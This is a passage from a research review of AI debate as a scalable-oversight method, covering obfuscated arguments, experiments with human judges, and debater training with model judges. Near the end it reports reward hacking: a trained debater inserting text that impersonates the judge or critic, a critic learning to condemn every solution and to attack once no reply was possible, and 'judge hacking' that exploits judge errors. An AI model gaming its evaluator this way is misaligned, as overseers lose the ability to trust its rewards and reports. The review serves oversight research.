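A more practical option is to deal with unstable arguments separately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, where a computer checks every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that need human judgement. This would work well if nearly all important questions were either precise enough for Lean or supported by plenty of separate evidence, which they call an optimistic hope.

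### How many real arguments are stable

How useful these protocols are depends on how often an honest debater can find a stable argument. UK AISI warned in its safety case sketch that a protocol isn't very useful if it gives no answer to a large fraction of the relevant questions.

People often decide hard questions by collecting many pieces of uncertain evidence, which is a reason for optimism. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small in empirical science and legal arguments for this reason. Li and colleagues hold that delicate arguments built on fuzzy human judgements deserve suspicion anyway. If so, a protocol that rejects them loses little.

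Chen and colleagues suggest creating stability by rephrasing a question or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. This reduces careless mistakes at the leaves but doesn't change the structure of the argument above them. If a conclusion depends on ten steps that must all be right, the split into those steps has a ρ of 10, however many people judge each step. Asking more people also doesn't help if they all share a misconception.

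Independent evidence is a better source of stability, if it exists. Brown-Cohen and Irving left open the theoretical question of whether stable arguments can exist without so much independent evidence, and the empirical question of how often debaters can find it in practice. If pieces of evidence that look independent share an error, the effective ρ is much higher than Bob calculates.

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asked which claims might have no stable argument. Barnes answered that the definition seemed to exclude any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a long conjunction (a claim whose parts must all hold) or a proof that needs every step. Under the current definition, such arguments can be checked, but checking them takes more debates. A conjunction of ten parts has a ρ of 10, and ρ values multiply down the tree. If Alice's argument consists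 of a majority vote with a ρ of 4, then a ten-part conjunction, then another such vote, Bob needs about 160 debates to expect to catch one lie, which is a feasible number for a developer to run.

If every step of a long proof is necessary, these debates save nothing compared with checking each step. Alice can present a proof with 1,000 necessary steps as one split into 1,000 parts or as three levels of ten-way splits, but the number of parts at each level multiplies to 1,000 either way. Barnes made the related point that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly a debate produces evidence about who is lying as it explores the tree.

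Barnes also gave Christiano's example of unsupervised translation. A model can learn to translate between two languages from separate collections of text, with no translated sentences. It may then translate a sentence correctly, but the evidence for that translation is spread over the way thousands of words occur in both collections. It's hard to see how a debater could turn this evidence into a short list of independent facts that someone who knows only one of the languages could check. She thought such cases might be relatively rare.

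Conjunctions are common in the tasks that researchers use to motivate debate. Chen and colleagues open with a language model that writes a legal contract, and note that training it requires checking that every passage is correct. With 300 passages, the claim "this contract has no harmful clause" has a ρ of 300. Checking a bill for a few phrases that give an official hidden powers, or a large program for a backdoor, involves the same kind of claim. Lean can't easily settle such claims either, because deciding whether a clause is harmful takes human judgement. They belong to neither of the two groups that Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope will cover most questions.

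The opposite claim, "this contract has a harmful clause", has a ρ of 1 if Alice can point to the clause. The protocol is therefore much better at confirming a fault that someone has found than at showing that no faults exist. For contracts, it may be better to rely on Bob to read the whole text and recognise any harmful clause, as in doubly-efficient debate. This approach fails when the harm comes from a combination of clauses that neither debater can identify.

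No one yet knows which realistic oversight tasks meet Chen and colleagues' robustness condition, and they list the question as an open problem. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Pfau suggested a way to start measuring this. The debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and the judge, who can't see it, would decide whether the proof uses a certain other theorem. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct but uses unusual techniques. The honest debater would then have to argue about which proof is more natural, much as a researcher does when advising a colleague on what to try next. Pfau considered such questions a good stand-in for research advice, and said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like there.

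## Experiments with human judges

The theorems about debate assume a judge who decides leaf claims correctly, or at least well enough. Experiments with people have mostly tested something simpler, whether reading a debate helps someone choose the right answer from two. In the main studies since 2022, judges read the whole exchange and then decided the original question, so these studies did not test recursive debate. They do show how people respond when one expert argues for the truth and another against it.

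### Judges who could check the text

The first of these studies, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), tested debates in which each side argued only once. It used science fiction stories of about 5,000 words from QuALITY, a reading test. Freelance writers read the stories, and for each question one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, each in at most 500 characters. Each writer also picked up to three short extracts as evidence, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had defended.

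The judges were 194 online workers, who had only 90 seconds with each story. In different rounds they saw the story alone, the story with the extracts, or the story with the extracts and the arguments. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the extracts but no arguments. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments didn't help because of the format, in which the two writers worked independently and could not point out each other's mistakes.

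Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added a round of rebuttals. One question asked what an alien ship was mainly concerned about. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer named bounty hunters instead of its masters. The honest writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The opponent replied that the masters were probably bounty hunters, and quoted a line comparing the passengers to rabbits in a snare.

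This time the researchers kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges could still see the story, and they could abstain. With a mild incentive to abstain, they were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and rebuttals. With a stronger incentive, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. None of these differences was statistically significant. A study with 16 judges could miss a small benefit, but the results show no sign of the large gains that others reported later. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the result, since two reviewers gave a sample of the arguments an average of more than 7 out of 10. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate does not help with reading questions, but thought it might still help with highly technical ones.

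### Hiding the text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used QuALITY questions again, but this time only the debaters could read the story. The judge saw their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. This design, called information asymmetry, makes the judge a non-expert by withholding information. General knowledge is little help because the stories are fiction. In 91% of the debates, the judge's opening estimate for each answer was between 45% and 55%.

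The same study introduced consultancy, which has since become the usual baseline. A single adviser argues for one of the two answers while the judge asks questions, and a coin toss decides whether the adviser defends the right or wrong answer. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of training on human ratings. A judge who always followed the adviser would be right only half the time, whereas a real AI adviser might be right far more often. An advantage over consultancy therefore shows that an opponent helps when the adviser may be lying, but not that debate beats an ordinary, mostly accurate assistant.

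The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve belonged to New York University's debate team and six to the research team. Debaters wrote up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could stop the debate at any point and lost a few points for each extra round. Leaderboards ranked everyone by how well they did in each role.

Judges chose correctly in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for the consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. The comparison was not fully controlled, because debates began in February 2023 but the team devised consultancy only in June, and the mix of participants changed in between. The statistical test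 also treated the sessions as independent, although the same few people judged many of them.

Judges made different mistakes in debate and consultancy. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A debate opponent can supply such evidence unasked. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had not used the evidence well, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round. Michael and colleagues concluded that better debaters and more patient judges would make debate more accurate, while more skilled consultants would make consultancy less accurate.

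Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 played the experts. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was a poor liar, so judges had little need of an opponent to expose its lies. They were right more often when an AI consultant was lying (87%) than when it was telling the truth (74%). Human consultants who lied fooled the judge 40% of the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, therefore made the AI debaters more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model, which had not seen the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. The researchers trained 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. In the final phase,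 these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

| Help given to the judge | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate beat consultancy both when the human judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could also ask questions along the way (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make them more accurate. Their confidence also helped predict whether they were right. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, about two thirds of the questions remained, and the judges answered 94% of those correctly.

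With model judges, Khan and colleagues could also vary how persuasive the experts were. GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurately as consultants did. Irving and colleagues had hoped for this pattern, in which training debaters to win also favours the truth. But companies had already trained the debater models to be honest, and the models often conceded when defending a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues accept that the result may not hold for models that are willing to deceive.

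### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate still helps when judges already have a view on a disputed question, as people usually do. From 650 candidates, the researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges rated factual claims as true or false before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy. GPT-4o argued both sides and could cite reference material.

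In 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% at the start to 70.1% at the end. In 448 consultancies, it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges tended to go along with the consultant. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49.3% kept it. When they started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 74.7% changed their minds.

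The difference between the two groups of judges is less certain. Debate ended 15.2 percentage points ahead of consultancy among people with mainstream views, but only 4.7 points ahead among sceptics, which was not significant (p = 0.2). A direct test of whether beliefs changed the effect of debate was not significant either (p = 0.13). Both groups gained about seven points from debate, so the results do not show that debate works only for people with mainstream views. Debate's lead was larger in the mainstream group because consultancy made that group worse and the sceptics slightly better.

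The two groups also started with almost the same accuracy, 64.2% and 62.0% in the debates. Someone's general attitude to the pandemic evidently is a poor predictor of whether they know, for example, that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The study therefore tested people who had strong opinions about the pandemic more than about the specific claims.

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge debates using personas based on the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs. These simulated judges were right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. It isn't clear why taking on the views of a sceptic or a believer would make a model more accurate.

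The newest study uses much stronger debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate in three turns of up to 100 words each. The debaters had no hidden text and no tool for verifying quotations. The researchers kept responses from 507 people, each of whom saw only one debate or consultancy and agreed not to look anything up.

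The questions concern ten scientific and technological achievements, with ten specific questions about each. Participants first stated a general belief, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements, in this case that the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research and gave up because such flights were not viable. After reading the debate, they chose again. The researchers balanced each group so that about half its members held the false general belief.

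| What participants saw | People | Right before | Right after | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate on the same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate on a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a viable way for people to oversee AI systems. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 but did not make them more accurate.

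### How strong the 2026 result is

The main result comes from a small number of people. Of the 92 who read a debate on their own question, 19 switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it. If debate had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. Carro and colleagues applied a strict correction for the many other comparisons they made, which raised the p-value to 0.028. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

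The size of the improvement is less certain, because people who held the false general belief started at only 20.0%. They rose to 44.4%, still worse than chance, and would also have improved if the debate had just made them unsure and they had guessed. But guessing can't explain why people who held the true belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%, since it would have pulled them down towards 50%.

Two other groups in the same study also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among the 127 people who were about to join a group discussion, and from 50.5% to 54.3% among the 105 who were about to discuss the debate with AI models. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own. Together with the 92, these groups make 324 people who did essentially the same task. Their accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching to the right answer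 and 25 switching away from it. The combined result is stronger evidence that debate helps, but it suggests a gain of about 10 points instead of 16.

The evidence that debate beat consultancy is weaker. The first debate group ended at 57.6% and the consultancy group at 48.8%, but with groups this small, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four. Comparing gains is fairer because the groups started at different levels. By a rough calculation, the gain among all 324 debate readers exceeds the change under consultancy by about 13 points, a difference chance would produce about one time in ten. Only 80 people went through consultancy, too few to establish whether debate works better.

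The questions are a more serious weakness. Carro and colleagues publish an example for each of the ten topics, and in all of them the true side says the achievement is real or under way, while the false side denies it. Judges with only a vague sense that the technology probably exists would therefore have chosen correctly in all ten. The true side can also cite names and dates. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater cites Concorde and the year it entered service, while the other can only deny that any such aircraft worked reliably.

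This also affects the test of whether the benefit carries over to related questions, because people who learn from one debate that supersonic airliners existed can use that fact to answer the next question about them. Even so, their accuracy after the debate was not significantly above chance.

The study covered only ten topics, so a few lopsided ones could account for much of the result. The researchers wrote the statements themselves from reliable sources, without having experts check them. One general statement they treated as true was that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether it is true depends on what counts as an organ. The study is good evidence that short debates between current models can correct some false beliefs about facts, but weaker evidence about questions where the truth could lie on either side and neither debater can name a decisive fact.

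### Juries and model judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. After the debates, they put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. With either method, the gain from before to after the debate had an adjusted p-value of 0.028.

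Much of this follows from the arithmetic of majority voting, which magnifies whatever advantage or disadvantage the individuals have. If three people err independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time, but if each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right just 42.5% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence added very little, raising the number of groups with the right result after the debate from 45 to 47. Where most members held the false general belief, even the weighted vote was right for only 44.4% of groups.

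Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. After people discussed the debate for 3 to 10 minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose. When people discussed it with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

When AI models judged the debates, the results varied. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though not significantly, and Gemma 3, a small four-billion-parameter model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o changed little. Because the models already knew most of the answers, Carro and colleagues also instructed some of them to hold the false general belief. Debate then helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly, but not GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.

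Panels of seven models were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but those models also had different personas, so either kind of variety could explain the improvement.

The paper's title contrasts people, who correct their judgements, with weaker models, which do not. This contrast concerns improvement rather than overall accuracy. The larger models, when judging from their own beliefs, were far more accurate than the people both before and after the debate. They therefore had little room to improve, and the debate could still persuade them to abandon correct answers.

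### Why the first studies found nothing

| Study | Debaters | Hidden from the judge | Turns per debater | Judges | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Freelance writers | Nothing, but only 90 seconds to read | 1 | 194 online workers, told after each answer if it was right | Story and extracts | No gain |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Freelance writers | Nothing, but only 5 minutes to read | 2 | Best 16 of 32 in a pilot | Story and extracts | 72.2%, against 74.8% |
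| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Mostly competitive debaters | The story | 2.7 on average | Same 19 people, with feedback | Consultancy | 84%, against 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | GPT-4 | The story | 3.8 on average | Same pool | Consultancy | 78%, against 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts | The story | 3 | 21 of 30, after training | Consultancy; no help | 88%, against 78% and 60% |
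| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o with references | No single text | 3 | 68 people, chosen for their views | First answer; consultancy | 63.2% to 70.1%; consultancy 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | No single text | 3 | One session each | First answer; consultancy | 41.3% to 57.6%; consultancy 51.3% to 48.8% |

Judges gained nothing from debate in 2022 but gained a lot in 2023 and 2024. The design changed in several ways between these studies, but the most likely cause is that the later ones hid the story from judges. In 2022, judges could look at the story and already had the extracts, and they were right about three quarters of the time without any arguments. In the later studies, judges without help were close to guessing, and the debate was their only source of information about the story.

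Another possibility is that the later debaters were better. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a study with model judges, describes the later work as showing that debate is effective with strong human debaters. But GPT-4 was a weak debater that often repeated its own quotations, and judges who started near 50% were still right in 78% of its debates. Skill may explain why debate beat consultancy when people debated and not when GPT-4 did, but it doesn't explain why judges learned so much from either.

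Longer exchanges probably don't explain the difference either, because in Khan and colleagues' tests GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately after one or two rounds, and human judges gained nothing from asking questions. Better judges may have contributed, although the two-turn study had already selected its judges and found no benefit from debate.

The two studies also used different baselines. In 2022, the researchers compared arguments plus evidence with evidence alone. In 2023, Michael and colleagues compared two opposing experts with a single expert who might be lying. Both results can be true, because an opposing expert may protect a judge from a liar without helping a judge who can already see the evidence.

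Much of the benefit of these debates may come from having two opponents search a long text and show the judge the passages that matter. An experiment by Khan and colleagues supports this. GPT-4-Turbo judged debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. It did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, because free argument made it easier to defend a wrong answer. In the one-turn study of 2022, people also did best with extracts and no arguments.

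None of the studies changed only the judge's access to the text, so this is still the leading explanation but has not been established. The studies without a hidden story fit it, because their gains were smaller, about 7 and 10 points, but they also differed in their subjects, judges and debaters.

### What a quotable text leaves out

Researchers can measure accuracy with a hidden story because they know the right answer and judges don't. But the hidden story gives the honest debater an unusual advantage. Both debaters accept the story as the final authority, it is short enough to read in full, and software guarantees that the quotations are real. A debater who invents an event can't quote it, and the opponent can quote the passage that contradicts it.

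Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates in which debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, they note, a liar could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge couldn't tell. They expect useful forms of debate to rely on trusted sources, experimental data or simulations. They add that a model may know things from its training that it can't easily cite.

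The judges in these experiments were also limited by lack of access to the text, not by an inability to understand it. QuALITY's own annotators answered 89% of the hard questions correctly when they could read the story without a time limit. Someone supervising a very capable AI system may have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both acknowledge that their results may not carry over to judges who are less skilled than the debaters.

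Carro and colleagues wanted a broader gap in ability, so they used a strong model and lay judges and hid nothing from the judges. But the judges mainly lacked facts they could have found in an encyclopedia. This setup is closer to everyday use of AI than hiding a story from judges, but it is still far from checking a research project or a large computer program.

### Could a flaw have stayed hidden?

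An obfuscated argument needs enough steps to hide an error, a debater with a reason to build it, and a question whose answer the honest debater can know without being able to find the error. No study in the table has combined all three since the physics debates of 2020.

Most of the exchanges were too short for an argument as long as Barnes and Christiano's physics trees. In the one-turn study, each writer had 500 characters and nobody could reply. The two-turn study allowed a single rebuttal. Carro and colleagues gave each debater 300 words in total, and Khan and colleagues allowed 450. The debates run by Michael and colleagues had no fixed limit, but they averaged fewer than three rounds.

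Incentives were a smaller problem. Parrish and colleagues paid their writers for convincing judges, and in the two-turn study paid them more for convincing judges of a wrong answer. Michael and colleagues ranked competitive debaters by how well they persuaded judges when defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues selected drafts for persuasiveness, although choosing the best of 16 short drafts puts little pressure on a model to discover a new way of cheating. The debaters in the studies by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues only followed instructions. Even motivated debaters had easier ways to win than obfuscation, such as leaving out evidence or appealing to a judge's mistaken intuition, which played a part in 29% of the debates that judges got wrong in the study by Michael and colleagues.

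The questions would have ruled out obfuscation even in longer debates. In a dispute about a story, the honest debater can look up any claim the opponent makes. Some questions depend on interpretation, but the debaters never have to defend a chain of calculations that neither can check. Claims about masks or Concorde usually depend on one or two facts. Carro and colleagues say that their questions are hard because of their content, not because they require many steps of reasoning.

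Michael and colleagues use the word "obfuscating" for consultants who kept relevant evidence from the judge. This differs from the obfuscated arguments problem because the consultants knew what they were hiding, and an opponent who had read the story could have revealed it. Their closest category to obfuscated arguments was debates that even an attentive judge would find hard to follow. These made up 4% of the debates that judges got wrong, or about one debate.

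The high accuracy in these studies is therefore no evidence that people can cope with obfuscated arguments. Michael and colleagues say their own result could mislead in two ways. On some questions, the best play by both sides might produce arguments too complex for the judge to follow. There might also be a dishonest strategy that defeats debate altogether, which their debaters never discovered or gave up on too soon. They thought finding such strategies would require putting debaters under much more pressure to win, which may be practical only with AI systems that can debate well.

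## Experiments with model judges and trained debaters

Training a debater requires more verdicts than people can supply. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* used about 5 million model calls without training any models. Researchers therefore often use a weaker language model as the judge. They choose questions with known answers, hide those answers from the judge, and count how often it decides correctly.

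Experiments with model judges and trained debaters can reveal weaknesses in the rules, because a debater that trains against one judge for thousands of debates may find errors that a few human debaters would miss. They can't establish how well people would judge. The debaters and the judge usually have similar designs and training data, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, warn that the gap between a person and a far more capable AI system may cause different kinds of failure. Carro and colleagues also found that people and models responded differently to debates.

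Some researchers expect the judge to be a model in practice too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), far too many for a person to judge quickly. They expect developers to use each generation of AI systems to reward the next, while people design the debate rules and audit the results. If they are right, experiments in which a weaker model judges a stronger one are small-scale versions of how debate would be used.

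### The first attempts, 2023 and 2024

In a 2023 progress update, Anthropic described training a version of Claude 2 to argue both sides of questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. Each side wrote one argument without seeing the other's, and software checked the quotations. A debater's reward was the margin by which the judge preferred its answer. Anthropic also trained the judge, another version of Claude 2, on the right answers.

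After 50 training steps, the judge was right about 77.7% of the time on 500 new questions, up from 73.1%. A judge trained on the same questions without seeing arguments stayed at about 67%. The debaters became more persuasive, but stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, so the gain seems to have come from training the judge. To reduce the harm from obfuscated arguments, Anthropic's plan allowed a debate to end undecided if neither side made a complete case, but in the experiments the judge always had to choose a side.

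Google DeepMind's 2024 study of weak judges tested whether debate helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides of questions from nine tasks, and four models of different strengths judged the debates. In three tasks, only the debaters could see an article containing the answer. Debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate on these tasks than it was alone, though giving the judge the article worked even better. Results were mixed on the five text tasks without an article, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. GPT-3.5 did better after a debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small Gemma 7B did worse.

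An analysis of 12 logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro misjudged suggests one reason. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use that information.

Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. For a more realistic comparison, the researchers separately examined the cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debates, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice and somewhat worse at accepting a right one.

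Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, kept the judge fixed and trained the debaters. The debaters were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and debated questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had first tuned on human verdicts from earlier studies. To train the debater without using the correct answers, they had it write pairs of speeches for the same side of a question and favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in that side, more strongly when the difference in confidence was larger.

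Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters learned to win (p < 0.000001). Training the same model as a consultant produced no similar gain. But most of debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when the judge read two consultants side by side, each arguing for a different answer without seeing the other's case. So on this task, the judge benefited more from reading both sides than from the rebuttals.

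In both training experiments, the debaters had to defend whichever answer they were given, so they could learn to argue better but not to choose better answers. Developers want models that give better answers, so most 2026 experiments let one debater propose its own answer and had the other criticise it.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of a model solves a problem, and another copy agrees or disagrees with the solution. A weaker judge, which can see the whole problem, then decides whether the solution is correct. For comparison, the first copy also defends its solution with no critic present.

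Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't score well by accepting every solution.

| Task | Debater, and problems it solves alone | Judge, and problems it solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 |
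| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two small changes are not statistically significant. A stronger debater isn't enough to produce a gain, since Qwen3.5-35B solved 13 percentage points more of the problems than its judge and its criticism still didn't help. In the three successful pairs, the critic distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's objections against the problem. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge checked much less after it received the criticism, treating the objection as one more opinion. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and that the three successful pairs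 were also the most capable.

In the successful pairs, the critic helped mainly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected correct solutions about as often as it did without the critic. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong solution does more harm in training, because it reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. Removing the rebuttals and leaving a single critique made no measurable difference.

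### Selection as a cheap substitute for training

None of this shows what happens when the debaters learn to win. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated that pressure in 2026 by sampling many arguments and selecting the most successful:

1. A model writes 50 solutions to a question and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. The judge reads each solution with each critique and estimates the probability that the solution is correct.
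3. The critic favours critiques that lower this estimate, and each solution gets its average score against that critic.
4. The proposer favours the solutions with the highest scores, and the researchers check how many of those are correct.

In "best of n" selection, a player draws n samples at random and keeps the best. If there are N samples, the one ranked r from the bottom has this chance of being kept:

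```
(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ
```

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the chance of selecting the top solution is about 18%, compared with 2% when n = 1. Arcadia Alignment could set n separately for each player, which is hard in ordinary training. The method costs about $500 a question including rebuttals, so the main results cover only 28 questions.

On programming questions, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval made the judge approve them more often, but they were correct less often. This is judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on programming questions and formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming questions and logic puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Selecting critiques for persuasiveness made no clear difference to accuracy compared with using a critic that simply followed instructions.

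If that held in real training, the two debaters would not need to improve against each other. But selection treats every question separately, so a proposer can't learn a trick that fools the judge on all of them. The debaters also had no hidden reasoning, to save money, and critics often raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge distrusted them. In preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer was no better than having no critic.

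### A critic that learned to reject everything

In July 2026, Wells and colleagues reported training debaters on competition mathematics. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed solutions and criticised them, and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged. The proposer's accuracy rose during training. The paper presented one run for each set-up. In these runs, accuracy ended higher with a critic than without one, but lower than when the reward came from checking the answers.

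At the same time, the judge became less accurate because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, whether or not it contained a mistake. In a longer version of the game, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

Accuracy can rise even with such a judge, because training compares several attempts at the same question and favours those that receive more reward. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Most correct solutions lose, but on average correct solutions still receive four times as much reward as wrong ones. This fits Elasky and colleagues' point that rejecting correct solutions does less harm than accepting wrong ones. Training would stop favouring correct solutions if the critic succeeded so often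 that they lost as often as wrong ones.

### Google DeepMind's training experiment

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a stronger model on harder problems. RLAIF, in the paper's title, stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. The debaters were copies of a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which never changed. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the test problems. The debaters' model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. Each debate went as follows:

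1. Alice reasons in private and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob reads it, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If she wins six of the eight, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

One model played both roles and learned from both. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. In one comparison, Alice argued alone before the same judge, and in another, a program that knew the answers rewarded her directly.

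| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge, after debate | 74.7% | Stays close to the peak |
| Answer checker | 77.3% | Stays close to the peak |

Debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the answer checker, or about 45%. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the gain. A developer who uses debate because nobody knows the right answers couldn't see when accuracy had peaked, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

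Without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by the 60% mark. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. In the debates, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but she did not develop the same impersonation tricks.

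To track the judge's errors, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth:

```
MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN)
      / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP = correct solutions accepted   FN = correct solutions rejected
FP = wrong solutions accepted     TN = wrong solutions rejected
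```

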